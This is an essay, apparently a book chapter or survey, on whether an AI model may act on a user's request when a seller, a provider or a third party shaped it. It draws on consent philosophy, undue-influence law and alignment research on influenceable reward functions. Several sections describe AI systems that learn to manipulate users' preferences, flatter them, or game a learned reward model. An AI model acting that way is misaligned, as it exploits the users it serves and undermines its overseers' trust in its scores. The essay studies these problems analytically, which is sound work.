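So an assistant can't decide whether a request has authority just by labeling the influence behind it "manipulation". Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the feature that makes people call an influence manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. In the countdown case, the features are a false deadline and timing chosen to catch Maya at a weak moment. They matter if they determined the order and are still affecting her when the assistant has to act. The assistant can address both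 by telling her what it knows and asking again the next day.

It also needs evidence of the influence itself. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller wrote a book about sales practices they considered manipulative. Sarah Skwire objected that they inferred manipulation from purchases they found irrational, and that this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. An assistant would make the same mistake if it thought £40 a month was a lot to pay for meals and concluded from that alone that someone must have manipulated Maya.

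## The view that it matters who did the shaping

Suppose a false countdown has hurried Maya into ordering. The seller relies on her request when it takes her £40, and the assistant relies on it when it places the order. If manipulation cancels a request outright, neither may rely on it. But the seller created the false countdown, while the assistant may never have known about it, so it seems odd to treat them alike.

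On a relational view, a request has authority for some parties and not for others. If a dishonest seller leads someone to want a product, that person's request can still permit an innocent assistant to buy it, even though the seller has no right to the money. Philosophers have developed this idea most fully in a debate about threats, where someone consents to something because a third party has coerced them.

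### A threat from somebody else

*Consent Under Pressure* (Millum, 2013) holds that a serious, illegitimate threat invalidates consent no matter who makes it. A robber who says "Your money or I mock you!" makes an illegitimate threat, but one too weak to control anyone's decision. If Flora tells her idle boyfriend Ivan that she will leave him unless he pays rent, the threat may well control his decision, but his payment is valid because she has every right to leave.

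Millum argues that the validity of consent doesn't depend on who made the threat. In Millum's example, a man threatens to beat a woman unless she gives $500 to somebody else, who knows nothing about the threat. When she escapes and asks for the money back, the recipient still has it and plainly ought to return it. Millum infers that her gift was never valid, because valid consent requires the person with authority over a decision to make it herself. The coercer made this decision for her by leaving her only one reasonable option.

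Millum argues that a person may sometimes act on consent coerced by a third party, even though that consent is invalid. Suppose a man will beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist has no interest in tattooing her and no other way to prevent the beating, and she asks him to go ahead. He may do so. Millum's rule is that a recipient who knows about the coercion may proceed only if this is a "reasonable joint decision", meaning one that both would reach if each took the other's point of view as seriously as their own. If the woman could fool the coercer by sitting in the parlour for an hour, the tattooist would have to offer her that instead. The rule also limits what the coerced person can ask of the recipient. A woman whose coercer orders her to sell her bike for $100 would rather have the $100 as a gift, but a buyer who needs a bike for work and can't afford to give money away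 may buy it.

Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, agrees that the tattooist acts rightly but thinks the woman's consent is valid. The tattooist doesn't wrong her and owes her no apology, and it would have been wrong for him to go ahead if she hadn't asked. Valid consent has these same effects, so Kiener sees no reason to call her consent anything else. He also thinks that Millum's rule wrongly brings in the recipient's interests. Suppose somebody will kill the tattooist if he does the tattoo, and the woman manipulates him into doing it anyway. Their joint decision is hardly reasonable, but he hasn't wronged her by going ahead.

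Kiener therefore separates consent "obtained by" coercion, which is invalid, from consent "merely motivated by" it, which is valid. A recipient can obtain consent by coercion in three ways:

- He exerts the coercion himself or collaborates with the person who does.
- He exploits it, for instance by charging the desperate woman five times the usual price. Her consent to the tattoo stands, but her consent to the price doesn't.
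- He helps it succeed by denying her a way out that would cost him little. Perhaps the coercer is a great admirer of the tattooist's work and would back down after one phone call, but the tattooist won't make it.

A recipient can fall into the last group without knowing about the threat. Kiener imagines a surgeon whose patient agrees to donate a kidney only because her uncle has coerced her. The surgeon should have noticed the coercion, and he could have seen her alone and issued a confidential statement that she was not a suitable donor. Because he missed the signs and didn't give her that way out, Kiener counts her consent as invalid.

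Kiener finds it harder to explain a case in which a stranger receives an envelope containing a woman's online banking password and a video of her writing it down at gunpoint. She has since escaped, and the stranger can't contact her. He obviously mustn't log on, but he has done nothing beforehand that could have invalidated her consent. Kiener answers that logging on would itself help the coercion succeed. Kiener accepts the odd implication that her consent is valid, or has no settled status, until the stranger acts on it. Millum's explanation is simpler, namely that her consent is invalid because someone pointed a gun at her.

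### The bodyguard's fee

Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, begins with a puzzle about a man whom a thug has threatened to beat up. If the man pays the thug to leave him alone, the thug has no right to the money, but if he hires a bodyguard, the bodyguard has a right to his fee. The puzzle is why the threat would invalidate the man's consent to the first payment but not the second, when it causes him to pay in both cases.

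Enoch answers that people always consent to one thing rather than another. The man consents to paying rather than taking a beating, but not to paying rather than keeping his money and being safe. Which contrast matters depends on what he can demand from the person he is dealing with. He can demand that the thug leave him alone without being paid, and he never agreed to give that up. He can't demand free protection from the bodyguard, who may treat the threat as a given. But if the bodyguard is in league with the thug, the man can demand safety from both of them, and his consent to the fee is no longer valid.

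Knowledge can also change what a recipient owes. Suppose the thug orders the man to pay a bystander. A bystander who doesn't know about the threat may accept the money, but one who does should take it only for safekeeping and return it once the danger has passed, because this protects the man and is little trouble for the bystander.

Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, resist the conclusion that coerced consent can be fully valid. Most of their cases concern sex, but the tattooist's dilemma has the same structure. Suppose the coercer will beat the woman unless she agrees to a tattoo, but does not require her to get it. Once she agrees, she is safe, so the tattooist should not tattoo her. If only getting the tattoo will save her, he may tattoo her. She agreed under equal pressure in both versions, so the difference must come from something other than her consent.

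They argue that consent under severe coercion is at most partially valid. Such consent weakens the tattooist's duty not to tattoo her but doesn't remove it, so he also needs a compelling reason to go ahead, such as saving her from a beating. Even then he wrongs her to some extent, and he should regret it even though he did the right thing.

A sincere request can provide the further reason. In one example, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. If she asks the bystander to smash the teapot, he may do it even if she values the two equally. If she only says that he can smash it if he likes, he should leave it alone. Bajaj and Tomlin explain that consent removes an objection to an act, while a request also gives a reason for it. A request-anchored assistant relies on the request for both. But Bajaj and Tomlin add that the bully must not have coerced the woman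 into asking. The countdown led Maya to ask, so her request can't easily make up for what her consent lacks.

These philosophers disagree about whether to call the tattooed woman's consent valid, invalid or something in between. They agree, however, that a recipient who knows about the pressure and can easily relieve it should do so before relying on her consent, and this agreement matters more for a system that has to act.

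### When the influence is manipulation

Manipulation poses a different problem from threats, because a threatened person usually knows what is happening to her. The woman in the tattoo parlour can explain her situation and say which outcome she prefers. Maya believes the countdown, so she can't tell the assistant that it is false, and if the assistant simply follows her preference, it will be acting on the seller's lie.

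A threat also leaves a person's preferences much as they were. Enoch points out that the threatened man would always have chosen paying over a beating, and the thug only made this preference relevant. The countdown is similar in one respect, because Maya agreed to subscribe today rather than lose the offered price, but never to subscribe today rather than decide tomorrow at the same price. Enoch's account therefore extends quite well to her, but it helps much less with Alice, whose assistant soothed her until she preferred fast food to health. She might accept the food whatever the alternative. Enoch treats the origin of such preferences as a separate question.

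Refusing has different consequences too. If the tattooist refuses, the woman is beaten. If an assistant declines to act on a manipulated request, the person usually loses nothing that she would miss once she knew the truth. Most cases of manipulation therefore lack the strongest reason for acting on coerced consent. Manipulation is also often easier to remedy. The assistant can stop the countdown from influencing Maya by telling her that it is false, whereas the bystander can't talk the thug out of his threat.

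Kiener limits his account of third-party coercion to severe, illegitimate threats. He also discusses the philosopher David Owens, who treats misleading someone into a promise like coercing her into it. Owens thinks either wrong can invalidate the promise only if the recipient took part in it or knew about it beforehand. The case of the surgeon who should have noticed the uncle's threats suggests that this view is too lenient on careless recipients.

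*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (Kiener 2021) is about influences on people's consent to medical procedures that are neither threats nor arguments. Kiener holds that such an influence invalidates consent if the medical professional could not justify it to the person affected, given what she can claim from someone in that role.

Kiener's example is Alan, who says publicly that everyone should volunteer for medical research but has never done so. A researcher named Carl ambushes him on live television and asks him to join a trial. Alan sees exactly what Carl is doing and knows how to dodge questions, but he is tired and says yes. Kiener thinks his consent is invalid, because a researcher has a duty not to sabotage a volunteer's decision. He allows that the same tactics might leave consent intact in some settings outside medicine. If a talk-show host had used them to get Alan to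 sing, for example, his consent might well have been valid.

Hidden influence can also pass the test. Betty has early cervical cancer and refuses surgery, partly because a racial prejudice stops her from trusting her black doctor. Kiener supposes that the doctor sends in a white nurse from Betty's religious community, whom Betty would believe about almost anything. The nurse tells her only to take the evidence seriously. Betty does, and chooses surgery for medical reasons. The staff exploited her prejudice without telling her, but they could defend this to her afterwards because it helped her pursue her own ends.

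An assistant could apply this test without measuring how much pressure Maya felt. But somebody has to decide what an assistant owes the person it serves, and that is much less settled than what a doctor owes a patient.

### What courts expect of a trusted party

Under the English doctrine of undue influence, a court can set aside a transaction that one person obtained by abusing another's trust. What happened between them in private is hard to prove, so judges use a presumption. If someone relied on another person to look after her affairs and then gave him a benefit that ordinary motives don't readily explain, the court presumes undue influence unless he can show otherwise.

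The House of Lords restated these rules in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), a group of appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Independent advice can rebut the presumption because it may show that the wife made up her own mind. But Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech, warned that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone else's influence.

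The banks in these cases had lent the money but had not influenced the wives. The Lords held that a wife's offer to guarantee her husband's debts is enough to put a bank on inquiry. The bank must then take reasonable steps to see that she understands the risk, but it doesn't have to discover whether her husband pressured her. Normally it gets confirmation from a solicitor who has explained the risk to her face to face, without her husband in the room. A bank that does this can ordinarily enforce the guarantee even if the husband did abuse her trust. So whether her signature binds her can depend on the steps the bank took, even if her husband obtained it in the same way.

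American agency law deals with conflicts of interest more directly. An agent acts on a principal's behalf and owes the principal loyalty, so he may not secretly take a commission from the other side or sell the principal his own goods. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the law, sets out in section 8.06 when a principal's consent excuses such conduct. In obtaining consent, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose the facts that he knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, unless the principal already knows them or doesn't want to. The consent must cover a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship, so a general waiver of loyalty isn't enough.

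The drafters and judges had people and firms in mind, but it is useful for assistants that neither doctrine requires anyone to decide whether a want is deeply the person's own. Instead, the trusted party who gains from the decision, and who has the records, must show that he dealt with the person properly.

### The assistant, the provider, the seller and the friend

If the assistant showed Maya the false countdown, it is like the thug who collects the money himself, and her request does not authorise it to act. It should tell her the countdown was false and ask again the next day. For a £40 subscription that she can cancel, this is probably enough. For a decision about her savings, she should also get independent advice.

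Shaping her request doesn't always count against the assistant. If it told her the true and fair figure for her takeaways, or made the argument about her free evenings, it could explain exactly what it did and why, and she would have no complaint. It would have more trouble explaining that it quoted £1.33 a day because she had shown no interest at £40 a month, so it should give her both prices before it acts.

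Suppose the provider designed the evening prompts to raise its revenue, while a separate program places the orders and has no record of the prompts. Enoch's point about the bodyguard in league with the thug applies here. Maya can make the same demands of a program the provider runs to collect the orders as she can of the provider itself. Otherwise a company could turn a manipulated request into a good one by passing it from one of its systems to another. The provider should make sure the program can show her who started the prompts and why.

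When the seller ran the countdown and the assistant has no reason to suspect this, the assistant may place the order. The seller still has no right to profit from his lie, and if Maya discovers it, she can fairly ask him for her money back. If the assistant knows that the price will be the same tomorrow, keeping quiet about it would be like the tattooist's refusal to make a phone call.

If a friend tells Maya that the offer ends tonight and the assistant knows that it doesn't, the assistant should correct him just as it would correct the seller. The shaper's identity matters more for the evening prompts. If a friend who loves the meals had texted her every evening for three months in exactly the provider's words, the assistant should place the order without further questions. The friend gains nothing, and the assistant has no duty to explain her friendships to her. The provider's messages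 call for disclosure and a second question, even though they left her with the same habit.

### When nobody did it

One objection to that last result is that Maya's habit is the same in both cases, so its source shouldn't matter. Philosophers have raised the same difficulty for theories of moral responsibility. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, examine theories on which manipulated people lack responsibility because they were subject to someone else's will. One of their examples, also from Mele, resembles Beth's transformation into a duplicate of Charles Manson. Psychologists give gentle Sally a killer's values, and she then commits a murder. Many people would say that she isn't responsible for it. But if a freak natural event did the same to Natalie, she would seem no more responsible than Sally, although nobody manipulated her.

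The objection also applies to requests. If Sally and Natalie each asked an assistant to give away her home, it would be strange for the assistant to hesitate over Sally's request but obey Natalie's at once. And if the assistant had no part in either change, it would pass the relational test in both cases. So the relational view can't be a complete account of authority. Some wants are so badly damaged that nobody has the authority to act on them, and only a test of the want itself can identify these.

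Still, it doesn't follow that the source never matters. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* contrasts a cancer patient, who must choose between the disease and unpleasant treatment, with someone whose assailant will kill her unless she "donates" a kidney to his sister. Both have terrible options, but the paper holds that only options narrowed by other people's coercion can directly invalidate consent. Maya's habit is ordinary enough that no one would worry if a friend had caused it. But the provider has to answer for the habit because it profits from her trust.

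### A provider that advises and sells

Maya may also ask the assistant which meal service would suit her. Suppose the assistant recommends a company that pays the provider £6 a month for every subscriber. The provider is then both her adviser and, in effect, the company's salesman.

Gerver's *Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2021) is also about threats, but its condition for valid consent helps here. Consent is valid if the person chooses from all the options that the recipient has a duty to offer her, and from none that he has a duty to withhold. Machan's merchant had no duty to mention a cheaper shop, but an adviser does, at least if he knows about it and it would suit the client better. A provider that invites the trust people give an adviser has the same duty.

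Under Section 8.06, Maya would also have to learn about the £6 before her consent could excuse it. She would learn very little about this recommendation from a line in the terms of service about possible commissions. But disclosure isn't always enough. On Kiener's view, Alan's consent was invalid even though he could see everything Carl was doing. If the assistant discloses its commission and then presses Maya when she is most tired, it still hasn't dealt fairly with her.

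This would not make every purchase through the assistant suspect, because the transaction must also call for an explanation. Lord Nicholls thought that without this requirement, the law would absurdly presume undue influence behind every gift from a child to a parent. A £40 subscription hardly calls for an explanation, but moving Maya's savings into the provider's own investment fund would. However, a provider can make a lot of money from decisions that are too small to look suspicious. If a million users take the subscription, the provider collects £6 million a month. The agency rule suits these cases better because it depends on the conflict of interest, not on the size of any one purchase.

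The relational view also deals with the earlier worry that a provider might dismiss Maya's request to cancel as the product of a rival's advertising. The presumption counts against the trusted party only when that party gains from the request. The provider loses money when Maya cancels, so it can't use its position of trust as a reason to question her.

### An assistant that did nothing wrong

Suppose a caller pretending to be from Maya's bank persuades her to ask the assistant to move her £9,000 of savings to a "safe account". The assistant had no part in the deception and gains nothing from it. In most of the philosophers' examples, the person who acts on the consent also receives what it grants. Here the assistant sends the money and the fraudster receives it, so the two can have different standing. The fraudster has no right to the money, but the assistant has done Maya no wrong by sending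 it if it had no way to know about the deception.

That verdict is correct about blame, but it doesn't protect her savings. Millum and Enoch both hold that an innocent recipient of coerced money should return it once he learns the truth. Enoch compares him to someone who finds a stash of cash and then learns whose it is. The same approach works for a subscription, which the assistant can cancel when it learns that the seller lied, but it fails if a fraudster has already emptied the account.

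The bank's duties in *Etridge* are a better model for large or irreversible requests. The bank had to act because of the kind of transaction, even without evidence that the husband had done anything wrong. Millum similarly holds that innocent ignorance excuses a recipient, but suspicion brings a duty to find out more. A sudden transfer of someone's whole savings to a new account is reason enough for the assistant to wait and ask Maya to ring her bank on the number on her card.

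If Maya makes the call and still wants the transfer, and the assistant has found no sign of fraud, it may go ahead, just as the careful bank may enforce its guarantee. Some victims will lose their money this way, but otherwise the assistant would overrule an adult about her own savings because of a suspicion it has tried and failed to confirm. If the assistant knows that the account belongs to a fraudster, however, it is like the stranger with the envelope, and may not finish the theft even if Maya asks again.

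## The view that the limit belongs on the AI system's incentives

Most of the views so far require the assistant to judge whether Maya endorses the want behind her request, how that want formed, or what somebody did to her. Some AI researchers would rather the assistant didn't judge wants at all. They would limit what developers reward it for, so that it gains nothing by changing her, and then let it act on what she asks. Defenders of clear requests wanted to forbid assistants from influencing what people want, and this view moves that ban into the assistant's training.

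### Wants that form when someone asks

This view is appealing partly because nobody has to list which preferences are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call writing such a list an "unenviable task". They would rather build a system with no systematic incentive to manipulate people's preferences than one with an incentive to encourage the right ones.

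People's preferences may also not be fully formed before anyone tries to sort them. Kanwal and Tran draw on decades of research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether researchers asked them to choose between options, rate them or price them. They conclude that asking someone about a preference helps form it.

This can happen even when what people value stays fixed. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had participants compare pairs of routes in a driving game. A route lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. The route with the higher total wasn't always the one on which the driver made better decisions, and a participant could prefer either. When the researchers trained participants in one way of comparing routes, or showed them the relevant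 calculations, their answers moved close to the standard the researchers had picked. In some settings, changing only the question had a significant effect. An assistant that asks Maya "Are you sure?" might likewise get a different answer from one that asks "Is this worth £480 a year to you?"

The same problem affects the data that developers use to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of these ratings express no preference, because people with no view on a question often answer anyway to be cooperative. When the researchers filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness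 flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues think a preference is more likely to be genuine, rather than noise, if it lasts over time, survives rewording, predicts what the person does and fits her related attitudes. Developers can use these tests to detect weak preferences, but not shaped ones. After a year of soothing, Alice's desire for fast food could pass all four. She might want it every week, however the assistant worded its question, and she would certainly eat it.

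*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that developers can't avoid sorting people's wants. If people's moral judgements change over time, and only some of the changes are legitimate, a developer has to understand how those changes came about to know which judgements the system should follow. A developer who declines to sort wants still has to train the system on somebody's evaluations, and that choice can unintentionally favour some wants over others.

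### A model in which the person can change

The usual model of a decision-making AI system, a Markov decision process, has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a fixed reward function that scores each move. Developers look for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

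"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions," by Carroll and colleagues, lets the reward function change. The model adds a variable, θ, for everything in a person's mind that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so two versions of the same person can score the same action differently. An action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ. Carroll and colleagues call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

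Different versions of a person may favour different policies. If no single policy is best according to every version the system could bring about, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. Developers can still calculate which policy scores highest, but only after somebody has decided which versions' scores to use.

In their main example, a system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows.

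| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best for both original Bob and converted Bob, because original Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them, while converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing.

Suppose developers train the system to maximise the sum of Bob's scores, and the Bob of each moment scores that moment's action. The original Bob still judges the first push and scores it −100. Every later push scores 100. Over two steps, pushing totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. Pushing therefore has the higher total from the third step, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step.

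The system has an influence incentive, meaning that changing Bob is part of the best way to score well, even though nobody told it to convert him.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired.

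Many people who object to converting Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana. But any rule based only on the states, actions, probabilities and scores has to treat the two cases alike. If converting Bob is wrong and nudging Diana is right, every such rule gets one of the cases wrong.

One reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts. If it included the fact that the conspiracy theories are false, or that Diana signed up for the trainer because she wanted someone to get her off the couch, the two cases would no longer match. But somebody has to decide which facts to include and how much each one counts, and that is the judgement about legitimate influence that a formal test seemed to make unnecessary. People may also disagree about Diana. Carroll and colleagues point out that nudging her could be paternalistic, since she might have good reason to want to be left alone.

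### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give a system. The objectives differ mainly in whose evaluation counts. In the table, Bob starts with his original outlook.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the system does to Bob | How the objective can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step scores that step | Converts him, given three or more steps | It rewards changing people into versions who give higher scores |
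| Final reward | The person at the end scores everything | Converts him, even in a single step | It ignores every earlier version of the person |
| Initial reward | The person at the start scores everything | Leaves him alone | It locks in the starting values, and can still change the person in order to satisfy them |
| Natural-shifts reward | The versions who would have existed without the system | Leaves him alone | It gives up on helping the person develop better than he would have anyway, and can still reward bad influence |
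| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how he changes | Leaves him alone | It may leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The present person scores the next step only | Leaves him alone | It misses later costs, and some influence pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One version that designers consider correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose the version, and satisfying it can still mean changing the person |
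| ParetoUD | Every version he could become, each comparing the policy with inaction | Leaves him alone | It often permits only inaction |

Standard RLHF for language models is most like final reward. People judge an answer after they have read it, when flattery or false confidence may already have influenced them.

Most of the objectives leave Bob alone, but he is an easy case because he starts with the outlook most readers would trust. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, initial reward and myopic reward both favour showing him more conspiracy content.

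### Real-time reward and the time horizon

Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. This seems fair, because the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. Recommender systems that learn to maximise engagement over time come close to using this kind of reward. They count a click as a success, whatever the user would have thought of the video a year earlier.

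Someone committed to this objective might argue that converting Bob is worth an unpleasant start if he truly gains 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the scores of different selves lie on a common scale. The selves could also score strategically. If original Bob knew what the system would do with his scores, he could rate the first push at −1,000, and influence would first yield a net gain at the thirteenth step instead of the third. Converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither self would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

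Another remedy is to shorten the horizon, the number of steps over which the system counts its reward. With a horizon of two steps, the system has no reason to convert Bob. A short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer to exert, and it leaves less time for influence to make up for any reward lost at first. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a person has two versions and can't change back. They prove that influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough, if the changed person can give a higher average score in the long run than the original ever would.

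But a system with a one-step horizon will choose clickbait, which wins a click now but makes the reader trust later recommendations less. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon might let a recommender learn to addict its users, which takes more than one step. Similar pressures apply to chatbots. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that training on people's immediate reactions favours agreement and validation over what would help them in the longer run, and that companies' retention goals make this worse.

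Looking further ahead also doesn't fix a score that a system can game. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a chatbot over conversations with a simulated patient, each up to four replies long. When the only reward came from a learned preference model, the chatbot's scores kept rising, but its results on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined.

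*MONA* (2025) offers a compromise between short and long horizons. The system optimises one step at a time, but its reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. The foresight therefore comes from the overseer, and the system gains nothing from long plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The system can still game the reward within a single step. Maya's assistant would not benefit from spending three months building her habit, provided that the overseer disapproved of the prompts, but an overseer working for a provider that wanted more orders might approve all of them.

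### Initial reward and lock-in

Initial reward seems to solve the problem directly. If everything is scored by the person's starting values, the system gains nothing from giving her new values that are easier to satisfy.

That works for original Bob. Over three steps, he scores doing nothing at 30 and constant pushing at −300. But suppose the developers first measure Bob's values when he is already a conspiracy theorist. Constant pushing now scores 300 and doing nothing −300, so the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his original outlook and wanted to be left alone, the system would push him back towards conspiracy theories, because it still uses the values it measured at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his values again periodically may not help, since Bob will give the same answers if he has never had the chance to change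 his mind.

Lock-in can also harm people who turn to a system for help. If someone approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot, a chatbot that maximised his initial scores would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

This objective can even reward an AI system for changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he hates it, and scores his new life at −10 a step. By his initial values, the assistant should still encourage him, even though fulfilling his ambition turns him into someone who rejects it.

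So a system can respect a person's original request and still treat her badly. An assistant with this objective would not help the addiction specialist who wanted to experience addiction and then changed her mind. Alice's assistant would permanently refuse her fast food, even after she learned the diet was pointless.

### When every version must agree

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight, and Carroll and colleagues devised it themselves. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person whom the system could bring about scores it at least as high as doing nothing:

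EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to that version. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. This allows influence as long as every version welcomes it, which matters for tutors and therapists, since people use them in order to change.

With Bob, only inaction passes. Original Bob scores three steps of inaction at 30 and one push followed by two steps of inaction at −100 + 10 + 10 = −80. More pushing lowers his total further. Converted Bob scores inaction at −300 and constant pushing at 300, but his low score can't disqualify inaction, because inaction always ties with itself.

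This happens often because each reachable version of a person has a veto, including versions who will never exist unless the system creates them. Suppose original Bob asks for help checking whether a story is true. If the system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist who would score that help below doing nothing, the help fails the test, even if the system doesn't intend to change him. A system with more ways of changing people faces more vetoes, so the rule is most restrictive for the most capable assistants.

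Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only option that passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice for a machine that spreads conspiracy theories, but not for an assistant that helps with languages. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Their objection is especially strong for a request-anchored system, because if Maya has asked for her subscription, doing nothing means refusing her.

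The rule can also allow too much. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, and so drinks two. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so frightening him passes the test. But his initial mild disappointment scores −1, and once he is anxious he scores his situation at −5. The test leaves out the harm of making him anxious, because each version of Charlie scores the outcomes with its own level of worry held fixed.

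### Letting the system earn nothing from the change

Two years earlier, Farquhar and colleagues had proposed a different method for parts of the world they call delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what we want for them and easy to harm them by acting on them deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method trains the system to ignore any benefit that would come from changing the delicate part, without scoring that part at all.

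Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and an ordinary agent would push him into the river to get past. They instead have the agent calculate its reward as if the person were still on the path, whatever it has done to him. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

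This is a path-specific objective, because an action's effects count only if they reach the reward along permitted paths. If Z is the delicate part of the world, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

U(a, Z_ā),

where U is its expected reward and Z_ā is how Z would have developed under some default action, ā. In Maya's case, Z would be her tastes. The assistant could earn reward by finding her a better meal service, but the developers would score the evening prompts as if her tastes had developed without them. Building her habit would earn the assistant nothing.

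If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, which seems to do him no harm. But it also takes that path after knocking him in by accident. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. When it knocked the person in by mistake, it continued down the cleared path and collected the reward of 10. The researchers think this flexibility is often desirable, and it fits a view on which requests count whatever their history. Still, most people who had knocked a man into a river would help him before going for the ice cream. An assistant that has accidentally shaped Maya's request should at least tell her before acting on it.

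The method needs an estimate of what would have happened by default. Designers could freeze Maya's tastes as they are today, predict how they would develop naturally, or simulate a trusted policy and use the tastes that result. The first option resembles initial reward and the second resembles natural-shifts reward, so they share some of the same problems. The estimates also depend on assumptions about cause and effect that experiments generally can't confirm beyond a single step. Designers can rerun the same events with a different action in a computer simulation, but not in Maya's life.

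### A budget for influence

Removing every incentive to influence people would rule out systems that people use to change themselves. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a conversational agent whose developers optimised it for users' behaviour over whole conversations. In deployment with real users, it improved long-term retention, and users showed more insight and more of the activity that therapists try to encourage. Versions that pursued a single objective developed faults such as sycophancy and discouraging users from disclosing things. The better version may well have helped people, but users also agreed with it more often, and skilled flattery would increase both agreement and retention.

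Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences and try to limit the amount. At each time t, they measure the distance between the preferences a person can be expected to have under the system's policy and those she would have under a baseline policy. Call this distance Δ(t). The system may use a policy only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t,

where B is a total budget for influence and δ_max is a cap. They intend the cap to limit the speed of change.

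Suppose, for illustration, that Maya's interest in her language course would stay at 8 out of 10 without the assistant, that B is 11, and that the cap δ_max is 2. If the assistant lowers her interest by 0.2 a week for ten weeks, the gap grows from 0.2 to 2, and the weekly gaps add up to 11. The policy is admissible, though Maya now cares noticeably less about the course. If the assistant instead lowers her interest by 1.1 in the first week and keeps it there for the other nine, the gaps again add up to 11 and never exceed the cap. The cap therefore limits how far her interest has moved at any moment, but not how suddenly it moved. To limit speed, designers would have to compare each week's gap with the previous week's.

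The formula also compares expected preferences, which are averages. An assistant that was equally likely to raise Maya's interest by 1 or lower it by 1 would leave the average unchanged and use none of its budget. An increase in interest uses as much of the budget as an equal decrease, so a good language tutor could run out of budget as quickly as a bad one.

The other constraints in *Constructive Alignment* partly make up for this. Epistemic integrity forbids worsening the factual errors behind a person's wants. It would stop an assistant from showing Maya the false countdown, and probably from quoting her £65 takeaway bill without mentioning the birthday dinner. Because it covers only factual errors, it would still allow the assistant to restate £40 a month as £1.33 a day if she still knew the monthly price. Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. It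 counts against an assistant that keeps tempting Maya to order food she is trying to cut down on, though Alice's assistant could satisfy it by soothing her.

Empowerment under uncertainty is more useful for deciding about requests. The less sure a system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep that person's options open. If Maya's assistant isn't sure whether her order came from the prompts or her own plans, it could choose a subscription she can cancel each month over a cheaper one that commits her for a year. It can do this without settling where the want came from. It should still tell her about the cheaper contract, because keeping her options open doesn't justify hiding one of them.

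### Influence without an incentive

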